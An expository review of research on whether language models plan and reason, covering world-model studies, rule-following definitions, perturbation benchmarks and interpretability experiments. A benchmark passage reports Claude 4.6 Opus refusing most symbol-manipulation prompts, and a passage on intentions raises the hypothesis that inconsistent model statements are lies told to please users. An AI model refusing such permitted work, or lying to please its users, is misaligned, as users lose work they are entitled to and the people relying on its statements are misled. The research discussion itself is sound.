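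If a table held 10¹⁸ stored replies, a message picked at random from the 5 × 10²³ sensible ones would have a two in a million chance of being in it. A handful of good answers to such messages would practically rule out such a table as the source of the replies. But people don't pick messages at random. They ask about the weather and famous riddles, and a much smaller table could cover those. This is why researchers care so much about whether test problems are new to the model.

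Ruling out the lookup table doesn't establish reasoning, because other methods that don't involve reasoning need far less storage. Block suggested combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. He thought such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. One could amend the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this is a condition on internal processing, so the criterion would no longer be purely behavioural.

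Block also described a computer that has no table of conversations but calculates the path of every particle in your body, and so types whatever you would have typed. Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either, but this is much more debatable, because the calculation would reproduce every step of your thinking.

### Habits and plans in animals

Animal researchers have long had to infer planning from behaviour, and they have found better tests than whether the animal succeeds. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. The two explanations predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes.

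Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit. After the rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, classically by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. It should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, and carry on if it was pressing out of habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of research on decisions in the brain, reports that animals tend to be sensitive to such changes after a little training and become more habitual after a lot of it. The same rat can therefore press the lever for different reasons at different stages of training.

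In a detour test, an animal learns its way through a maze, and the experimenter then blocks the usual path without changing the reward. A memorised sequence of turns no longer works, but an animal that knows how the passages connect can work out another route. The psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze without any reward quickly found the shortest route once food appeared. He took this as evidence that they had learned a "cognitive map".

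These tests are more informative than ordinary success because the experimenter changes one relevant fact and keeps the rest of the situation familiar. They still don't reveal how the animal uses its knowledge. A rat that stops pressing the lever may have imagined the consequences, or it may just have stored one link from lever to food and another from food to nausea.

### The same tests on language models

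Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned tests of this kind into written prompts. In one, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest contains $50. Starting in the lobby, the model should choose room 2. The prompt then changes something:

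| Test | What changes | Best choice from the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | The chest in room 5 now contains $100 | Room 1 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | The usual door to room 6 is blocked, but room 7 leads there through room 8 | Room 7 |

Testing both kinds of revaluation is useful because a system that stored only where each first choice ends up could adjust to a new reward but not to rerouted corridors.

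The eight models tested, including the GPT-4 of 2023, managed some of the simpler layouts. On others they invented routes that didn't exist or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the results didn't support a ready-made ability to plan. Those models are now very old, so the test's design is more interesting than their scores.

These prompts also differ from the animal experiments, in which the rat has a habit from long training and the test sets that habit against new facts. In the rooms problem, the model reads about the old arrangement only a few sentences before the new one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the animal experiments by training transformers on sequences of turns by taxis in Manhattan, so that the models had to learn the streets in training. The models learned to predict the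 next turn from the pickup point, the destination and the turns so far, and the best one made legal turns 99% of the time. But route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours, and the street map implied by the models' outputs looked little like Manhattan, so the researchers concluded that the models had no coherent map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the best of these models and found a map. From the activations at one layer, they could recognise 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also altered the activations to put the taxi's encoded position next to its destination, and checked whether the model's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the model was using the map.

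The taxi model's failures came from overlap between its representations of intersections, thousands of which are packed into a small part of its activation space. When the signal for the current position is weak, the representation of a different intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but isn't legal where the taxi is. The detour test replaced the model's choice three times out of four with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. This put the taxi in situations that were rare in training, where it was late in the ride but still far from the destination, and the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the model recovered much of its performance.

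Failing a detour test doesn't show that a system has no map, because it may have one and lose track of its position. Having a map also doesn't show that the model plans routes. This model chooses among legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", which favours turns towards the destination. A driver can cross a city this way without comparing routes.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to outcome devaluation. Seven recent language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations in response to pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as which country's people it would save. Judges who couldn't see the consequences compared the two pieces. If a model were working to bring about the outcome it preferred, its work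 should have been better when that outcome was at stake. The models' preferences didn't become incentives in this way.

It would be hasty to conclude that these models act out of habit, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. They may have been doing their best every time, as a conscientious doctor does whether or not she likes the patient. A clearer test would make the preferred outcome depend on which action the model chose, because doing equally good work in both cases then wouldn't make sense.

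A system can also fail such tests because the task is too hard for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore first measures what the agent can do, then changes its grid world in ways that keep the difficulty the same. The agent's behaviour stayed consistent under those changes, as we would expect if it was pursuing the goal and not repeating a familiar route. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals did influence it. The researchers also probed its activations for information about the goal, since behaviour alone couldn't settle whether the agent was pursuing it.

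### What competence at many goals implies

Experiments like these test one change at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what follows if an agent does well at a large range of goals. The paper defines a world model as estimated probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and an action.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. An agent is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number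 of sub-goals in the sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem then states that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

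|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 at a depth of n = 11, 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but if it meets that standard at n = 1,001, it must still have the probability right to within about 0.07.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Imagine a sticky switch that works on 70% of presses. The agent must press it 100 times and choose whether to aim for it working at most r times or more than r times. The pressing is the same in both cases, so a competent agent should choose according to how often the switch works. It should choose "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. By trying every value of r, the researcher finds that an ideal agent changes its choice at about 70,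 which gives a probability of about 0.7. A less competent agent may change at a different point, and the error bound allows for this. Repeating this for each state, action and outcome produces the whole model, without anyone looking at the agent's activations.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

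The result requires depth. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which it can do without representing how likely that action is to work.

LeCun thinks planning requires a world model. The theorem shows that an agent can't become competent at a wide range of deep goals without one, but it doesn't show that the agent plans. It applies to every competent policy, whatever the architecture, so it would apply to a gigantic table like Block's that listed a good action for every history and goal. We could extract a world model from that table, just as we could work out the length of the lunar cycle from a printed tide table, although neither table calculates anything. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy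 encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If training has already fixed a good response, the agent may not need to search through possible futures at run time. Evidence of search has to come from elsewhere, including from inside the network.

The theorem's original proof assumes full observation and a deterministic policy, but a chatbot sees only a small part of its user's situation and usually samples its words. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result beyond those conditions. Applying it to a particular language model would still require showing that the model is competent at the required goals. A model that isn't competent might still have a good world model and use it badly, as the taxi model did.

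### Whether models behave consistently enough to have intentions

Planning in the everyday sense also involves intentions. Someone who intends to catch the 8:15 train will set an alarm, and will run if it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough to justify crediting the models with beliefs, desires and intentions.

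*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This makes whether a system has them largely a question about behaviour, since no particular internal state has to correspond to each belief. Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of what Aunt Bertha would say, is awkward for this view because her beliefs and desires would predict its replies very well. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, or could argue that the table is the better explanation once we know about it, but the second reply relies on facts about the machine's inner workings.

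The best behavioural evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss comes from coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running programs. These agents split a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. They often write out a plan and follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and intends to fix it.

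Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user sets the goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its tendencies come from a mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions. The first two don't seem to weaken the claim that the agent plans much, since an architect designs what the client asks for, and a person with severe amnesia can plan how to get across a room. The mixed origin of the agent's tendencies matters more, because there may be no single goal that explains what it does.

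They consider instability the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is choosing means to an end. They offer two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing verse has no interest in chess. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the behaviour, and that a model's inconsistent statements are lies rather than evidence that it lacks beliefs.

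The first reply is enough for many claims about planning, since a plan only has to last as long as the task. But it fails if rewording the request mid-task makes the agent abandon its plan. The second reply could explain almost any output unless someone specifies in advance what a model disposed to please its user would not do.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. They report no experiment of their own but propose putting models in games with other players to see whether the models' strategies persist when the prompt changes. In earlier work by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 made more generous offers in a bargaining game if it had previously played the recipient. That could be learning from experience or just the influence of earlier text. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by rewording the rules in some games and changing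 the payoffs in others. A player with a settled aim should keep its strategy when only the wording changes but revise it when the payoffs change.

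## Following rules and treating equivalent problems alike

Rewording a problem can test for reasoning as well as for planning. If you use a rule to work out that the snow will melt, you should be able to use the same rule to work out that the ice cream will, because the rule doesn't depend on what is melting. Some researchers go further and say that reasoning is just the exact application of rules.

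### Beliefs, evidence and rules

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, set out a definition of this kind. They describe a reasoner by its state at each step t:

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

Bₜ stands for the reasoner's current beliefs, which may be starting assumptions or conclusions from earlier steps. Eₜ is the evidence it has received from outside, and Rₜ is its set of rules. A rule can be a law of logic, a formula or a policy for choosing actions. A programmer may have written it, or the system may have learned it from data.

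In each step the reasoner takes in any new evidence and applies a rule r to get its new beliefs. It then applies a "meta rule" m, which can change the rules themselves:

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

Rₜ₊₁ = m(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁)

In Broome's example, you believe that if it is raining, the snow will melt. You look out of the window and see that it is raining. You then apply modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", and come to believe that the snow will melt. The meta rule leaves your rules unchanged here.

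You can follow the rules exactly and still be unsure of the answer. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your car battery is flat, and then you notice that the headlights are dim. If 90% of flat batteries and 10% of good ones cause dim headlights, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if and only if it results from applying one of the reasoner's current rules to its current state. The reasoner must apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are true. If the "rain" was really a neighbour's sprinkler, your conclusion about the snow was valid but unsound. Validity doesn't depend on how the reasoner picks its rules, so Lawrence and Maasch accept that a reasoner could pick them at random and still reason validly.

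Lawrence and Maasch call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms needed for valid steps. The name comes from the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a conscious person but has no experiences. A perfect reasoning zombie would behave like a real reasoner in every situation, and they regard it as purely theoretical. They think imperfect ones already exist, but leave open whether today's reasoning models are among them. A zombie might get answers right by memory or guesswork and write a persuasive chain of thought to go with them, so they don't accept accuracy or written steps as proof of reasoning. In their slides for a conference talk, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), they leave out zombies and mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

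The definition satisfies the independence requirement because it doesn't mention tokens or require the reasoner to use language. It also allows each state to depend only on the previous one, so Højer's description of language models as Markov chains doesn't rule them out. Lawrence and Maasch (2026) titled the revised version *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, stressing that neural networks could in principle qualify.

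### What the definition lets through

Suppose a small corpus contains "the cat" three times and "the dog" once, and no other word ever follows "the". A word-pair model (a word-count model that looks back only one word) gives "cat" a probability of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 after "the". If it also has a rule to pick the most probable word, it prints "cat". In Lawrence and Maasch's terms, the evidence is "the", the new belief is "cat", and the step from one to the other is valid because the model applied its rules exactly.

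Lawrence and Maasch accept this result. Their own examples include a general version of the word-pair model, and they describe large language models as a more complex version of the same kind of prediction. They say false output wouldn't make the process invalid, because the rules don't require the output to be true. They also agree that a program that answers "4" to every question meets the standard of rule application, though "vacuously".

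They count any deterministic program as a reasoning process, because at every step it carries out the one instruction that applies. Block's table of conversations then qualifies too, since looking up the next line is a rule. This is awkward for the idea of a reasoning zombie, because Block's machine is about as clear an example of one as anyone could imagine, yet it follows its rules perfectly.

The cases that aren't supposed to count as reasoning are also less clear than they look. Lawrence and Maasch say that a stream of consciousness isn't reasoning, because one thought need not follow logically from the last. But a daydream that always moves to the most strongly associated thought, from beach to ice cream to childhood, works in the same way as the word-pair model, which does count.

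They respond to the trivial cases by saying that fitting the definition is "not necessarily meaningful in itself". Useful reasoning must also suit its purpose, so a program that does arithmetic has to give correct answers. Their checklist for researchers includes whether a system carries out a useful, nontrivial process that goes beyond ordinary machine-learning inference.

That is a sensible question to ask about a product, but it means the definition doesn't separate reasoning from imitation unless the word "nontrivial" does, and Lawrence and Maasch don't define that word. Requiring soundness wouldn't help much. The program that always answers "4" is right about 2 + 2, and a detective who reasons carefully from a false alibi has still reasoned, even though the conclusion is false.

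### Which rules the system is supposed to follow

The definition becomes more demanding if someone says in advance which rules the system should follow. Suppose a child always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, and so writes 52 − 37 = 25. Every step is valid under the child's own rule, but the step in the units column breaks the rule the teacher taught.

Whether a language model with greedy decoding meets Lawrence and Maasch's definition depends on how we describe its rules. If the rules are the additions and multiplications that its weights specify, followed by the choice of the most probable token, the model applies them exactly every time, even when it makes a logical mistake. If they are the rules of logic or arithmetic, it breaks them whenever it makes a mistake. The same is true of people, whose neurons obey the laws of physics even when they get a sum wrong. Lawrence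 and Maasch leave it to the researcher to specify the beliefs, evidence and rules in each case, so we can't choose between these descriptions from the definition alone.

In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris thinks philosophers should give up the rule-following model altogether. On this view, reasoning is something a person does, and it must reflect the person's own take on the evidence, which rule-following seems unable to capture. This would explain why the arithmetic in a network's layers seems irrelevant to whether it reasons, since the network carries out that arithmetic whatever the evidence is about. But the view would be hard to test, because researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a network to have a take on anything.

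A defender of rules can more simply require the rule to be about the problem. "From 'if P then Q' and 'P', conclude 'Q'" is about premises and conclusions, while "multiply these activations by these weights" isn't. The word-pair model fails this requirement because it continues a sentence about rain with whatever usually follows the last word. Block's table still passes for any conversation short enough to be in it, so the criterion must also require more problems than a table could store.

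People who can reason also make mistakes, so one mistake does not show that a system cannot reason. Researchers therefore usually measure how closely a system's answers follow a rule.

### Højer's two measures

Højer proposes two such measures. One is how far a model's predictions move when somebody changes a text in a way that preserves its logic. Højer uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

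TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Suppose a model reads "Every whale is a mammal. Moby is a whale. Is Moby a mammal?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, "no" 0.06 and "perhaps" 0.04. Swapping the first two sentences changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.10 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10. It would be 0 for a perfectly consistent model and 1 for two distributions with no tokens in common. Højer then sets a limit, ε, on the distance for any change of the kind in question. If replacing whales with bats moves the predictions by 0.30, ε can't be less than 0.30, even if every other change moves them less.

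The other measure is how reliably the model gives a high probability to the conclusion that a rule licenses. For every set of premises x and the conclusion y that follows from them, the model must satisfy

p(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

If the model gives the right conclusion probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80 on three modus ponens problems, δ must be at least 0.20, because the worst case again determines its value.

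The program that always answers "4" gets a perfect score on the first measure, because its answer never changes. It fails the second whenever the correct conclusion isn't 4. But a program that always answers "yes" passes both if "yes" is the right answer to every question, so the researcher also needs similar-looking problems where the conclusion doesn't follow, such as "Every whale is a mammal. Rex is a mammal. Must Rex be a whale?"

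Differences in wording can also distort these measures. If a model says "yes" to one version and "certainly" to the other, the distance can be close to 1 even though the answers agree. A reasoning model's first output token is even less informative, because it usually begins the chain of thought rather than the answer. Most experiments avoid both problems by checking whether the final answers are correct.

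### New names, new numbers and small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models treat equivalent school mathematics problems alike. They took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that require only basic arithmetic, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of people. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, and gave these to 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to think step by step.

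Templates make memorisation much less useful. If a question has three numbers and each can take 50 values, there are 125,000 versions even if the names stay the same. A model may have seen the original question and its answer in training, but it can't have seen most of the variants.

The researchers also made harder versions by adding clauses that matter to the answer, and misleading versions by adding a clause that doesn't. The results for four of the models, in per cent correct, were as follows:

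| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the questions affected the models' accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching questions to similar ones from training, and that some of the original questions had probably leaked into the training data.

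The drop in the second column is weak evidence for this. A model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run will often score anywhere between 80% and 94% on a particular hundred, so the original score might have been lucky. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that a proper comparison must allow for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they defend their own.

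GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation between its 50 tests as a sign of fragility, on the grounds that a pupil who really understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much. But anyone who gets some questions wrong will do better on some tests than on others. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. Independent answers, each with a 79.1% chance of being right, would have given about 4.1 points. We therefore learn little from the variation beyond the fact that the model gets about a fifth of the questions wrong.

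Adding relevant clauses changes the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model treats equivalent problems alike. In one template, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version, about a hotel room phone, adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so an hour costs $18. This version takes more steps to solve, and a person would make more mistakes on it too.

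The irrelevant clauses are much stronger evidence, since the drops are far too big to be chance. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gives today's prices for school supplies and includes the detail that they were 10% lower last year. Liam owes $291 at today's prices, but o1-preview worked out last year's bill and answered $261.90.

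School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so a reader could guess that the small kiwis were meant to matter, which might excuse the mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested something close to this explanation by putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, to show exactly which steps were needed. Llama3-8B did no better, although some weaker models improved a lot, which the researchers found notable but didn't explain. The same guess also wouldn't excuse the mistake in the Liam problem, which asks what he should pay now.

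Oddly, these mistakes don't make the reasoning invalid under Lawrence and Maasch's definition if the rules are those of arithmetic. Once o1-mini has decided to subtract, it correctly calculates that 88 − 5 = 83 and 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. It chose the wrong rule but applied it exactly, and the choice of rule doesn't affect validity. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the same answer as evidence that the model isn't reasoning. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and someone who can't tell which steps a problem calls for is bad at that, however well they subtract. Their view is closer to ordinary usage, since a pocket calculator can do the arithmetic in a word problem, but much of the difficulty is deciding what to calculate.

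### Right answers that are unlikely as text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a failure that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the question. They argued that a system's weaknesses often reflect the problem that shaped it, as human back pain reflects a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Language models are first trained to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

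One of the 11 tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". Decoding means moving each letter back 13 places, whether or not the result is a sensible sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words but only 13% when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. In a counting task, it correctly answered 30 when there were 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in writing than 29.

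The wrong answers could be fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common shift on the internet. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours the right text by 20 to 1, but a wrong text is 100 times as probable as the right one in ordinary English. If the model combines the two, the wrong text comes out five times as likely. People do something similar when they read a smudged letter, and it usually helps them. A model that worked like this would be breaking the rule of the cipher while following Bayes' rule, so Lawrence and Maasch could call the same step invalid or valid, depending on which rule they had in mind. Combining the two would still be a poor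 method here, because the letters are legible and the model has no need to guess.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it did much better. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable texts to 92% for the most probable, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. It also did well on most of the unusual versions of familiar tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

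The effect of probability was smaller in some tasks but persisted. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview was less accurate when the answer was improbable, and it tended to write more hidden working. Some differences appeared only when the task was harder. For example, o1-preview sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did worse at reverse order when all the words began with "i".

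Accuracy can hide a difference in difficulty. For acronyms, o1-preview was almost perfect on both versions but used far more tokens on the unusual one. It may still have been following a rule, since people also take longer over an unfamiliar procedure. But the extra tokens suggest that it wasn't running one general procedure that works the same way for any letter position, as a short computer program would. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the effect by handing such tasks to a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as a Python interpreter. The answers would then follow the rule exactly, although the credit would belong to the model and its tool together.

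### How later models do

All these models are now old, and later ones are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports new tests based on the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions included distracting material. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

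*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a broader test that applied 13 transformations to mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much further for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Those models handled changes of vocabulary fairly well but had trouble when the researchers distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually. In Højer's terms, their predictions changed a lot under transformations that didn't affect the mathematics.

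Claude 4.6 Opus had an average drop of 52%, but mostly for a different reason: it refused to process the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. Anyone who uses such scores to measure rule-following should count refusals separately.

Typing errors still reduce accuracy. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean text with and without its "Thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering. With simulated keyboard errors, the Thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 percentage points, more than any other leading system in the comparison. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the disruption, possibly because an early misreading affects everything the model works out from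 it. But a problem with a typing error isn't always equivalent to the original. "Shre" is obviously "share", whereas "sixtt" could be "sixty" or "sixth", and a solver who picks the wrong one may reason correctly about the wrong problem. Accuracy fell most in school mathematics, which fits this explanation because a single word often decides the answer there.

A model's accuracy can also fall sharply on particular problems when its average drops only slightly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from competition mathematics. On one problem, GPT-5.2 went from 100% correct to 60% when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning. On another, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 20% after experts altered the problem. The researchers picked these cases to show that their changes could disrupt a model, so we can't infer from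 them how common such failures are.

They do matter for a strict criterion, because Højer's limits depend on the worst case. If the 100% and 60% are good estimates, the two distributions of final answers differ by at least 0.40, so ε must be at least 0.40 even if no other rephrasing has any effect. A model can therefore be close to perfect on average and far from following the rules exactly. Even a perfect average wouldn't prove that it had learned the rules in general, because GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024 and developers can train their models on thousands of problems made in the same way.

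## Computing intermediate steps inside the network

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answers follow a rule, but not how the model reaches them. Another criterion for reasoning requires the model to compute an intermediate result from the question, represent it in its activations, and use it to reach the answer.

Claims about unwritten reasoning need causal evidence that the intermediate result helped produce the answer. It isn't enough that the system can name the result afterwards. A quiz contestant who has memorised the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" may also know that Dallas is in Texas and say so when asked for an explanation, even though that fact played no part in producing the answer. Finding the result with a probe isn't enough either, which is why Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that claims about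 unwritten planning need causal evidence.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, their employer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It wrote nothing in between, so if it used Texas as an intermediate step, it did so within a forward pass.

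The researchers built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Haiku's activations from 30 million features. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for an identifiable concept, such as Texas. They labelled each feature active on this prompt by looking at other texts that activate it. They then grouped related features and traced which groups strengthened which others. The Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, and the Texas and "capital" features then both strengthened the features for saying "Austin".

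This diagram describes the replacement, so the researchers checked it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they activated those features in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

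A stored question-answer pair can't explain that result, because it would link this question to "Austin" and contain nothing about Sacramento. Damaging the pair might have produced a wrong answer or nonsense, but the edit produced "Sacramento", which would be correct if Dallas were in California. So on this prompt the model was finding the capital of whichever state its activations represented.

Each step could still be a lookup. A list that answers ten questions about the home state of each of 300 cities needs 3,000 entries. One table giving each city's state and another giving ten facts about each of the 50 states need only 300 + 500 = 800 entries, and a new city adds one entry instead of ten. A database that combines these two tables meets the criterion, although few people would say it reasons. The criterion does exclude Block's table of conversations and the word-count model, since neither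 computes an intermediate step. Excluding the database as well would require more than computing and using an intermediate step, such as choosing which steps to take.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so Haiku may have partly memorised this answer. They chose the example from their successes, and their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can use a two-step route, but not a reliable guide to how often it does.

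### The same swap on many questions

Anthropic published a more systematic test in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that finds, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in a layer's activations that on average makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

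They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the substitute at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one implied by the substitute in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap is hard to interpret because the model may have taken a shortcut, or it may have represented the intermediate result in a way the method didn't capture.

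A successful swap might also be misleading if the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8". The researchers therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model worked out the animal before the number of legs.

Longer calculations can show a similar pattern. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing out any steps. In successive layers, the most strongly represented number was 21, then 42, then 49. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that each step happens in later layers than the one before. A network whose steps don't follow this order could still meet the criterion, which only requires that the answer depend on the intermediate result.

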